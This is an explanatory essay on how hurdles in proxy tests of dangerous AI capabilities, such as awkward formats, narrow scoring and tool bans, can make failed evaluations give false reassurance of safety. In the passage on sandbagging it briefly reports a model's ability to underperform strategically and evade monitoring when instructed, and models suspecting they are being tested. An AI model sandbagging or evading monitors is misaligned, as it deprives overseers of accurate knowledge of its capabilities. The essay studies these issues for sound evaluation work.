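# Extraneous difficulty in proxy tests of dangerous AI capabilities

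## Why a failed test is taken as evidence of safety

AI developers and outside evaluators run dangerous-capability evaluations to learn whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into a power company's network or designing a biological weapon. They cannot let the model attempt the real thing, so they write a safe, gradable substitute. When the model scores poorly, developers often argue that since it failed a test easier than the harmful act, it cannot do the act itself, and releasing it is safe, at least in this respect.

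A test can be hard in ways that the harmful task is not. A model that could do the harm can fail the test because of a puzzle format that no attacker would face, a clumsy text editor, a missing manual or a one-hour limit. Such a failure does not support the claim that the model is safe.

A *threat task* is the harmful real-world task that a developer claims a model cannot do, under the conditions a real actor would have. A *proxy task* is the safe, gradable test that evaluators use in its place. An *inability argument* is an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes this as the argument evaluators implicitly make whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

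### From risk model to safety claim

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) made the argument explicit for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries already use safety cases. The template concerns a hypothetical model.

The top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide it into a claim about novel kinds of attack, which they leave to monitoring after release, and a claim about conventional attacks, which testing can address. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little or no security knowledge, uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities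 in critical national infrastructure as well as a professional with one to three years' experience could. The threat task is to carry out this attack with up to $1,000 and several weeks. The developer starts with the easiest risk models, reasoning that an AI model that cannot enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones.

Goemans and colleagues choose capture-the-flag challenges as the proxy tasks. These are security exercises in which the solver looks for a "flag", usually a random string somewhere in the target system. A script can grade them by checking whether the solver has found the flag. One suite covers the discovery of vulnerabilities and another their exploitation. Each has a pass threshold, which evaluators ideally set from *human baselines*, the measured performance of people on the same task under stated conditions. Here, the baselines are the scores of the analyst and the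 junior professional when they have only internet search. Evaluators then run the model inside a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and passes its actions to the test environment. If the model stays below the threshold, evaluators infer that it cannot raise the analyst to the professional's level, and so that this risk model is of no concern. Once the other risk models have been ruled out in the same way, the developer can call the conventional cyber risk acceptable.

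Inferring safety from a failed test depends on how the test suites relate to the attack. Goemans and colleagues call the proxies adequate if the model's failure to reach the threshold in either suite implies that the risk model is of no concern. Failing one suite is presumably enough because an attacker needs both to find a vulnerability and to exploit it. This also means that the whole safety claim can rest on one badly built suite.

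Elsewhere, the template uses a much weaker standard, describing proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability. Suppose ten models rank in the same order on a suite of hacking puzzles and in real intrusions, so the rank correlation is perfect. If an awkward answer format halves the number of puzzles each model solves, the ranking stays the same, but the strongest model may fall below the threshold even though it can still break into a water utility. Correlation lets an evaluator compare models with one another, but to conclude that a model *cannot* do something, the evaluator needs to know that a model with the dangerous capability would pass the proxy test.

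### What has to be true of the proxy

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states the condition that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, so every model able to do the threat task must also be able to do the proxy task. A proxy with this property is *strictly easier* than the threat. A test can be shorter and simpler than the real act, and easier for most people, without being strictly easier, because some model able to do the real act may still fail the test. A later comparison of the two tasks' demands defines this ordering precisely.

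Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worry mainly that evaluators will test one route to the harm while the attacker, or the model acting on its own, takes another that does not require the tested skill. They think evaluators might rule this out for human misuse if they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do, but they do not see how anyone could rule it out for models acting autonomously. Extraneous difficulty breaks the same condition without any alternative route. The evaluators may have tested the right route but unknowingly added an obstacle that does not exist in the real world.

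A failed test is evidence of safety only if nearly every dangerous system would pass it. Designers can easily miss this because they naturally ask whether a pass would be worrying. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about evaluations he had worked on at the AI developer Anthropic, Duvenaud (2024) gives the example of a model that guesses his password by looking at him. Anyone would find that frightening, and a pass would be strong evidence of danger because so few harmless systems could manage it. But a failure would not show that a model is harmless, since a burglar or a competent hacker would fail too. Making a test more spectacular usually means that fewer dangerous systems would pass it, which makes a failure weaker evidence of safety.

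A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), argues from this asymmetry that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, and that a failure to bring out a capability is not on its own strong evidence that the model lacks it. The AI Security Institute's staff are more hopeful. They think the template gives a good argument for models of low enough capability, and they advise less confidence as scores approach the threshold. The positions are closer than they look, since "on its own" leaves room for a failure that comes with a good case for the proxy. But the institute's advice assumes that scores rise with capability, and extraneous difficulty can prevent that. If every run ends in a rejected answer format, a weak model and a strong one both score zero, far from the threshold,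 and the developer is wrongly confident that the strong one is safe.

### Extraneous difficulty and its neighbours

The *target skill* is the skill that evaluators mean a proxy task to test. *Extraneous difficulty* is difficulty in the proxy task that comes neither from the target skill nor from the conditions of the threat task. A *hurdle* is a feature of the proxy task that adds extraneous difficulty. The *miss rate*, which measures the size of the resulting problem, is the probability that a model able to do the threat task fails the proxy task. A proxy task strictly easier than the threat task would have a miss rate of zero. Few real proxies will be that easy, so evaluators have to ask how large the miss rate is and how strongly a failure still indicates that the model can't do the threat task.

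Educational testers met the same problem long before anyone tested language models. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick calls it construct-irrelevant difficulty, where the construct is the quality the tester wants to measure. His example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading. Poor readers get scores that understate what they know about the subject. He adds that the reading demand is relevant if the tester only wants to predict performance in a later activity that also requires reading. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities likewise cannot tell from the test alone whether a feature is extraneous. In a hacking test, for example, missing documentation for a system is an extraneous difficulty only if the real attacker would have the manual.

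Messick grants that people will dispute such labels and calls the matter "tricky and contentious". He also names the reverse fault, construct-irrelevant easiness, where stray clues let people answer correctly without the skill. In an inability argument, stray clues may cause a false alarm, but extraneous difficulty produces false reassurance, which suits a developer who wants to release. Goemans and colleagues list a similar way their argument could fail, in which evaluators under commercial pressure choose tasks on which the model does poorly.

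Psychologists have a related concept, the auxiliary task demand. Millière and Rathkopf (2025), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply it to language models, using an experiment by Hu and Frank on grammar. One method asks a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence. The other compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The probabilities differ from the explicit answers and often show a better grasp of grammar. Asking for a judgment therefore adds a demand that lowers performance, and the demand is auxiliary because judging sentences explicitly differs from tracking grammar. To count as extraneous difficulty, a demand must also be absent from the threat task.

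Millière and Rathkopf also warn that a task demand can be trivial for people but serious for a model. Some researchers took language models' failures on letter-string analogies with a scrambled alphabet as a sign that the models could not reason by analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models of the time did badly without a code interpreter. Today's models would have less trouble counting, but a designer who finds a step effortless is still unlikely to consider that a model might find it hard.

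A low score can also result from too little *elicitation*, which means bringing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, a harness or further training. Goemans and colleagues call this prosaic underelicitation when evaluators do less than the attacker in the risk model foreseeably would. They recommend that evaluators keep improving the setup and have independent reviewers read the *transcripts*, the full records of the model's outputs, actions and results in each run. Evaluators should stop only when they see no more *spurious failures*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses this term for failed runs whose cause is easy to fix and is not a limit of the model's capability.

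Weak elicitation is a fault in how the evaluator used the model, whereas a hurdle is a fault in the task. One old case involves both. Barnett and Thiergart recount that GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a better harness from Project Naptime, a Google project that uses language models to look for vulnerabilities, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it had several. The gain from the harness points to weak elicitation. The gain from further attempts points to a hurdle. An attacker at his own keyboard can also try again, so a single-attempt rule is a hurdle in a test for that threat. So is a tight *token budget*, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, if the attacker could afford a larger one. The distinction between the two faults is not sharp, because the tools missing from the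 original harness would also have been a hurdle if the rules of the test had forbidden them.

A model may also fail a test it could pass by deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models very unlikely to be capable of this, but later evidence casts doubt on that view. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform strategically without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The testers obtained such results largely by instructing the model to evade, so the results show that it has the ability but not whether it would use it unprompted. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being under test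 more often than any other recent Claude model. Still, even a perfectly cooperative model with the best available elicitation can fail a proxy task because of a hurdle, so evidence against sandbagging and weak elicitation does not rule out this kind of failure.

### Inability claims in late 2026

The inability argument has become much weaker in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI still placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, below that threshold, but said it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model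 found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. This evidence does not depend on a necessity condition, because the model succeeded at something close to the threat task itself. OpenAI's safety claim for Astra therefore rests on refusals, misuse classifiers, monitoring and restricted access. Anthropic also relies on safeguards. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 has classifiers to block exploit generation, and that Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of the same model, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities.

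An argument that relies on safeguards can still include a claim that a model lacks some capability. In its misalignment section, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The same section lists among its limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

Developers also still claim that their models cannot automate AI research, though this is disputed. In July Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff, and in November it held that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold either. The commentator thezvi rejects the November decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate refers to a different internal model, which thezvi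 considers reasonably close in capability. Proxy tasks matter less in this dispute because it concerns the effect of models in daily use.

Failed tests matter most for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5.1, released in September, could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It denies, "with some uncertainty", that the model reaches its higher threshold, CB-2, which means functionally replacing the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence for that denial and noted that it depends on human-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of was from May. When a claim rests on few separate tests, an extraneous difficulty in any one of them weakens the claim more.

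Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. The model's system card, as quoted by thezvi, describes one of the exercises behind that judgment, in which teams used the model on demanding scientific scenarios. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Some of the weakness looks like a lack of the skill being tested, since the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. But the teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes to particular product surfaces and tool use and not necessarily to the model's capability. A weapons programme with months to spare could probably repair or replace such tools, and to the extent that it could, the low scores understate how much the model would help it.

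## Comparing the demands of the proxy and the threat

Before running any model, evaluators can look for hurdles by comparing the demands of the proxy and the threat task. They list every skill that either task requires and rate how much of it each task demands, using one scale, say from 0 (not needed) to 5 (very demanding). Suppose a model can do a task whenever its level in every skill is at least as high as the task demands. The proxy is then strictly easier than the threat task if it demands no more of any skill than the threat task does.

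The condition is that pᵢ ≤ tᵢ for every i, where pᵢ is the proxy's demand on line i and tᵢ is the threat task's. If it holds, any model with the skills to meet all the threat task's demands also meets all the proxy's, so every dangerous model passes. If pᵢ > tᵢ on even one line, a model whose skills exactly match the threat task's demands can do the harm and still fail the test.

For example, the threat task might be an intrusion into a company's network, and the proxy a hacking challenge in which the solver must also decode a flag.

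| | Threat task | Proxy task | Skill of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability finding | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Tool use | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Puzzle decoding | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Planning | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Total demand | 9 | 8 | |

The model in the last column can carry out the intrusion but fails the proxy, because its decoding skill is 2 and the proxy demands 3. It fails even though the proxy has a lower total and needs far less planning. It would still fail if the designer cut every other demand to 0, leaving a proxy of (0, 0, 3, 0) with a total of 3. To ensure that every model capable of the intrusion passes, the designer has to reduce the decoding demand to 0.

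The hurdle would do no damage if every model good enough to break into the company could also decode at level 3. Language models' skills tend to improve together, but not always at the same rate. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measured the abilities of 15 models and found that one model could be ahead of another on some abilities and behind on others. Very large models were strong on knowledge, while models trained to reason at length gained most in logic and mathematics. A designer who wants to justify a hurdle on these grounds therefore needs evidence that models with the dangerous skill also have the skill the hurdle requires.

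The list has to cover the demands of both tasks, and designers can easily forget those of the proxy. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the AI security company Pattern Labs, advises designers to start from the decision that the test will inform, then describe the threat, derive the critical capabilities and set a threshold. This is a sensible way to choose what to test, but the resulting list contains only what the threat requires, so it leaves out puzzle decoding. The designer also has to go through the finished proxy, from reading the instructions to submitting the answer, and add everything the solver must do.

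Gekker and colleagues also want designers to check that no route to a pass is easier than the intended one. This check puts a lower bound on the test's difficulty, which evaluators need when a model passes. An inability argument depends on failures, so evaluators making one need an upper bound.

The same comparison matters when a developer takes failure on the easiest threats as evidence about harder ones, as Goemans and colleagues do. Some threats can't be ranked from easier to harder. A spear-phishing campaign takes a lot of skill at persuasion and little at finding software flaws, and an attack through an unknown flaw may need the reverse. Failure at one is weak evidence about the other, so the developer needs a proxy for each.

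### Which difficulties are fair

The threat task's ratings must describe the real actor's situation. A time limit, noisy data or a penalty for detection is therefore fair in the proxy only if that actor would face it to the same degree. The data analyst in the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues has several weeks, so a one-hour limit would be unfair even though his time is also limited.

Whether a demand is extraneous depends on the attacker. In a case from Gekker and colleagues, a decision maker worries that software developers employed at critical infrastructure might attack it from within. The networks are monitored, and malicious code that basic security products catch would probably do no damage. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest a threshold that includes moving through the network undetected, and a proxy for this threat can fairly penalize detection. But making the model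 begin by scouting the target from outside adds extraneous difficulty, because an insider already knows the target. The same step would be fair if the attacker were an outsider. If a safety claim covers both kinds of attacker, evaluators need either two proxies or a single proxy that matches the less demanding threat for each kind of difficulty.

Gekker and colleagues say that optional limits on time and on the number of attempts can adjust a test's difficulty without changing its focus, or can imitate constraints that real attackers face. Both uses may be reasonable in a test that ranks models, but only the second is safe in an inability argument, because a limit added just to make the test harder can stop a model that no real constraint would stop.

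### When skills compensate or ratings are wrong

The line-by-line rule assumes that strength in one skill cannot make up for weakness in another. Psychologists call skills that can make up for each other compensatory. Zhou and colleagues give the example of recognising a person, where being good at recognising voices helps if the picture is too noisy.

A model that can compensate for a weak skill may fail the proxy yet succeed at the threat task, even when the proxy is rated no higher than the threat on any line. Suppose a model has a vulnerability-finding skill of only 1 but is excellent with tools. It can do a threat task rated 3 for vulnerability finding by running a commercial scanner, but it will fail a proxy rated 2 on that line if the test environment has no scanner. Barnett and Thiergart raise a similar worry, that an attacker will take a route the evaluators did not test, but here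 the attacker needs only an ordinary tool.

Strong skills can also partly make up for weak ones. Zhou and colleagues examined how much this happens on written benchmarks. They subtracted each demand from the model's ability and put the difference through a logistic curve, which gives 50% when the two are equal. They then combined the results, along with a term for lucky guesses, in a generalised mean. Its exponent, r, controls how much strong skills offset weak ones. When r is very negative, the mean depends almost entirely on the lowest result, while r = 1 gives the ordinary average. Of the three values they report (0, 0.25 and 1), 0.25 best separated successes from failures, though by a small margin. On those benchmarks, strong skills therefore seem to have partly offset weak ones.

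With r = 0.25, the formula gives the model about a 73% chance of success at the intrusion and 69% at the proxy, using the four lines of the worked example and leaving out guesses. If only the weakest line counts, the chances are 50% and 27%. With the ordinary average, both are about 75%, because the hurdle cancels the proxy's advantage in planning. These percentages only illustrate the formula, which was less well calibrated than the trained predictors in the same paper.

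When success is probabilistic and the proxy demands no more than the threat task on any line, the formula still gives every model at least as good a chance at the proxy as at the threat task. But a model with a good chance of passing the proxy can still fail it, so even a proxy without hurdles has a miss rate above zero.

Wrong ratings can hide extraneous difficulty. In the example, both tasks have a tool-use rating of 2. If the test's text editor is more awkward than the designer thought and the true demand is 3, the proxy has a second extraneous demand that the table does not show. When any rating may be off by one level in either direction, the proxy has to be rated two levels below the threat task on a given demand to be sure of not exceeding it. This margin makes the test easier, so more harmless models will pass and cause false alarms. Where the threat task demands nothing, as with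 decoding, no margin is possible, and the designer can only try to remove the demand from the proxy.

### Why designers build hurdles in

Most hurdles exist because they solve some other problem for the designer, and the most common is probably the need for automatic scoring. Goemans and colleagues note that designers can usually convert even complex, multi-step exercises into capture-the-flag challenges. But a real attacker has no flag to find and submit. The need for automatic scoring also affects ordinary benchmarks. When Zhou and colleagues chose their benchmarks, they left out tasks that require long passages or have several valid answers, because automatic graders handle these unreliably.

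Designers also have to remove the danger from the task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of replacing a plan for acquiring dual-use biological materials with a protocol for making a harmless protein of similar structure. The new task may need laboratory knowledge that the original did not. Safety concerns can also restrict the test environment. Gekker and colleagues point to earlier evaluations that Phuong and colleagues ran without internet access, although real attackers are usually online.

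Another reason to cut internet access is that a model can look up a published vulnerability, and then the test no longer measures whether it can find a new one. If the solution was in its training data, the model may not need to look it up. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend new tasks, or old ones so heavily disguised that recognising the original is harder than solving the new version. The solver may then also have to see through the disguise. Gekker and colleagues also mention red herrings, such as variable names that refer to unrelated cryptographic standards, which can badly impair a language model's search for flaws. Some real code is confusing in this way, but most programmers do not choose names to mislead.

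Sometimes designers want a harder test because models have begun to pass the old one. Zhou and colleagues describe a common method they call amalgamation, which combines many easy items into one question and gives credit only if all the answers are right. A model that gets each of ten additions right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time, even though no single addition is harder. Whether this is fair again depends on the threat. An attacker may have to get ten steps right in a row, but he can often notice a mistake and repeat the step.

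An evaluator who has to run hundreds of attempts has good reason to cap the time and token budget of each to keep costs down. An evaluator who wants to compare models will give them all the same prompt, tools and budget, even if one of them works badly with that setup. This makes sense for a ranking, but an attacker will use whatever setup suits his model best.

### Demand ratings in practice

Zhou and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to rate demands in this way, though on ordinary written benchmarks rather than tests of dangerous capabilities. They wrote rubrics for 18 scales, which run from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover cognitive skills such as logical reasoning and spotting relevant information, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each step up a scale means, very roughly, that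 a tenth as many people could answer the question. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. One of Meta's Llama models had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Evaluators can then compare models and tasks scale by scale, much as in the table above. In the paper's illustration, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) is predicted to fail an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the item's demand on the second scale exceeds the model's ability.

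People and GPT-4o largely agreed on the ratings. Five of the paper's authors rated 900 items, with three rating each item. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, their agreement averaged 0.83 before they discussed their differences, and GPT-4o's agreement with their eventual consensus averaged 0.86. This shows that the rubrics are clear, but not that two items rated 3 are equally hard for a language model, because the levels refer to what people can do. Millière and Rathkopf's warning about steps that are trivial for people also applies here.

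Prediction is a better test of the ratings. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor to forecast from the ratings alone whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. They scored it by how often it ranked a success above a failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Across the 15 models, the average score was 0.84 when the predictor had seen other questions from the same tasks, 0.81 for entirely new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks, where the better of the two rival methods reached 0.69. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. A real intrusion differs more from a proxy than one set of written questions does from another, and today's models are far stronger than o1. Ratings of this quality can help a designer notice a hurdle in a proxy, but they are not reliable enough to show that it has none.

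The study also offers evidence that hurdles are widespread in ordinary benchmarks. A set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also demanded considerable competence on several other scales. Zhou and colleagues also point to a predictor that scored 0.74 using only three "extraneous" features: how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess. They take this as a sign that popular benchmarks do not measure what their makers claim. The score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first two features correlate strongly with the real skill demands, and leaving out all three lowers the full predictor's score only from 0.84 to 0.83. Length is also a fair demand in a proxy test when the attack itself takes weeks.

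An earlier approach, the *measurement layout* of Burden and colleagues (2023), makes the assumptions about compensation explicit. A layout is a statistical model of how a task's demands and a system's hidden capabilities together produce success or failure. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the evaluator rates the demands of each item, observes the results and uses Bayesian inference to estimate each capability and the uncertainty of the estimate. In the worked example, a failed run would leave open whether the model lacked decoding skill or something that matters to an attacker, and a few items that demand only decoding would help to separate the two. Building the layout and rating the items takes experts a lot of work, so Zhou and colleagues automated the rating.

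Vaccaro and colleagues propose a single number instead. They study *harmful capability uplift*, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm when a model helps, compared with existing tools. To judge whether uplift on a proxy predicts uplift on the real task, they rate both tasks on 18 features, including expertise, programming, tools and detectability, and compute a similarity index:

S = Σ wᵢpᵢtᵢ ÷ (Σ wᵢpᵢ × Σ wᵢtᵢ)

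Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i. A logistic curve turns S into the probability that the proxy is valid, where "valid" means that uplift on the two tasks correlates at 0.25 or more. For the protein example, they report an index of 0.78 and an 88% chance of validity. They assumed the curve's parameters for illustration, and say the features and weights still need empirical testing.

The index has a worse problem for inability arguments than missing data. Swapping the proxy and the threat task leaves S unchanged, so S cannot show which is harder. With equal weights of one quarter, the intrusion and its puzzle-laden proxy also score 0.78, and the same curve would give that proxy an 88% chance of being valid. The threshold for validity is also low, since a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The formula is also flawed, because doubling every weight halves the result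 when it should leave it unchanged.

The individual ratings are more useful than the index calculated from them. In the protein example, the proxy demands slightly more programming and social engineering than the acquisition plan does (0.2 against 0.1 for each). These numbers are hypothetical, but a designer who meant to rely on a model's failure would want to correct those two mismatches first.

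## Puzzle formats, answer formats and scoring rules

Demand ratings can show that a proxy test makes extra demands, but not how much those demands lower a capable model's score. Published disputes and audits give some idea of the effect when the demands come from the puzzle format, the definition of success or the scoring.

### Contrived puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which started a public dispute about what puzzles can reveal about a model's limits. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and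 no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping two sets of checkers along a line and rearranging stacks of blocks. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. They could use up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.

In all four puzzles, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the tower with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, Claude failed with only three pairs, where 11 moves are enough. The researchers tried putting the solution method in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and it did not help. They concluded that the models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain complexity. An evaluator could easily make a similar inference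 about dangerous capabilities, which the study did not address, and conclude that a model cannot plan a long attack because it failed a planning puzzle.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply written largely by the model Claude Opus. The boat in the larger River Crossing puzzles held three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs, so every model scores zero on those instances however capable it is. Lawsen also objected to the length of the answers. A tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at his estimate of 10 per move, far more than the limit. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models managed it with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though he admits he ran too few trials for a reliable figure.

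But the limit cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,500 tokens. Lawsen thinks the models stopped early to keep their answers short, and he quotes one answer that broke off "to avoid making this too long". In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable instances and the towers of more than 12 disks but kept their conclusion. They point out that with eight disks the first error came at around move 40 of 255, which looks more like a mistake than an attempt to save space.

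Later replications mostly support Shojaee and colleagues on the Tower of Hanoi and Lawsen on River Crossing. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and it still struggled at around eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the same model solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four. It did badly with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. Su, Marques and colleagues (*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, 2025) let two models move one disk at a time and showed them the new position after every move. Both models' performance collapsed on smaller towers than when they had to write the whole solution at once, often because they got stuck in loops.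 However, the researchers ran each model only once, and both models are now old.

The collapse may not reflect poor reasoning. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) attributes failures on long, repetitive tasks to small errors that build up until the model produces a wrong token. Its formula, which has only two adjustable numbers for each model and prompt, fitted the measured accuracy well in many cases across eight such tasks but failed completely in one.

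If slips of this kind are the problem, a better harness should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the tower with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. They gave each move to a separate call of a fairly small model, which saw only what it needed for that move, and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

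pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

A model that chooses the right move with probability p = 0.99 makes a mistake about once in 100 moves. If a move must lead by four votes to be accepted, the error rate falls to about one in 100 million. Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into steps beforehand, so their result shows that models can reliably execute a long plan, but not that they can devise one.

Shojaee and colleagues banned tools because they wanted to measure the models' own working, and they compare this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The ban is reasonable for that purpose. But an attacker can let the model write a program, run it and vote on the results. In a proxy for the attacker's task, a ban on these methods therefore adds difficulty that the real task lacks. This is true even if Shojaee and colleagues are right about how models reason, so an evaluator making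 an inability argument does not have to settle what counts as reasoning.

The simplest redesign is to let the model submit a program or work through tools, and to grade the outcome. A pass then means less, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are so common that a model may have memorized one. The designer therefore needs a new problem or, better, a realistic task that experts have to build. An ordinary search program can check that each instance of a puzzle has a solution, but checking a realistic task usually requires somebody to solve it. The instructions should also require no more than the marking does. Lawsen noticed that the block-stacking prompt required the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Computers can easily find a good solution, but finding the shortest is known to be hard, so a model that followed the instructions may have spent effort on something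 that earned no credit.

Some puzzles are best left out of a test because they have little to do with the capability being tested. Gekker and colleagues point to a well-known hacking competition, often used to test models, in which some challenges have little to do with security. In one, the solver must find a path through a maze stored inside a neural network. Removing such challenges has little downside for the evaluator beyond making the test suite smaller.

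### A single permitted target

A capture-the-flag challenge gives credit only for its flag, while any useful weakness may be enough for an intruder. A test that tells the model to reproduce one named flaw is similarly narrow.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 tasks of this second kind, built from real flaws in 188 software projects. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, receives a description of a known flaw and the code from before the repair. It must produce an input that crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one. An input that crashes both counts as a failure, even if it exposes a different flaw.

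Without extended reasoning, the best combination was Claude Sonnet 4 in the OpenHands harness, which succeeded on 17.9% of the tasks. Extended reasoning raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 7.7% to 22.0%. Wang and colleagues examined inputs that had also crashed repaired versions and found 17 incomplete repairs and 10 previously unknown flaws. They then let agents search 431 projects for any flaw, and the agents found another 25 unknown ones. They give the total as 34, presumably because one was found twice.

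The scoring rule hardly affects the average. Even crediting all 10 accidental discoveries to a single agent would have raised its success rate by less than one percentage point. But if the threat task is to find an unknown flaw in widely used software, those 10 inputs matter more than the rest of the score, and they were all officially marked as failures. A developer who cited a success rate of about 20% as evidence that the agents could not find new flaws would have been wrong. The discoveries do not show how often an agent succeeds, since they come from runs with several harnesses and 11 models. They are also crashes rather than working attacks, which usually take more skill.

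The named task is also easier than an open search in one respect, because the description gives the approximate location and cause of the flaw. The agent needs less skill at searching, but it must trigger the specific flaw described. An agent that is good at finding weak spots but poor at following a vague description might therefore do better at the open search.

The success rates are now mainly of historical interest, since Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered nearly 90% of a different set of published vulnerabilities, as mentioned earlier. Newer benchmarks also cover more of the work. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses 920 flaws from 139 projects to test whether agents can discover, demonstrate and repair a flaw. Repairing flaws is a defender's job, so an inability argument about attackers should use separate results for discovery and demonstration. If an agent had to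 complete all three stages to score, one that was able to help attackers could fail only because it was bad at repairs.

A designer can remove the hurdle by accepting any genuine flaw. Software can do part of the checking. Wang and colleagues used sanitizers, which are checks built into a program that stop it and produce an error report when, for example, it misuses memory. Experts then have to work out whether two crashes have the same cause, whether the flaw is new and whether an attacker could use it, and report it to the software's maintainers. The evaluator also can't give a percentage score, because nobody knows how many flaws the code contains. The test is also hard to repeat later, because the maintainers will have fixed some of the flaws.

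An easier compromise is to keep the score for named flaws, but also run every rejected input against the latest version of the program and report any new flaws alongside the score. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the designer can place flags behind several weaknesses and accept any of them. This takes longer to build, and someone has to check that each route works and that none is much easier than the threat task.

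### All-or-nothing marking

Suppose an item lists eight statements about a laboratory procedure, and the model has to judge whether each is true. If it is right on each statement with probability 0.9, independently, it gets the whole item right with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. An evaluator who gives credit only for a perfect item, as in the Virology Capabilities Test, will report 43%, while one who marks each statement separately will report 90%. To get 90% of whole items right, the model would have to be right on about 98.7% of the statements.

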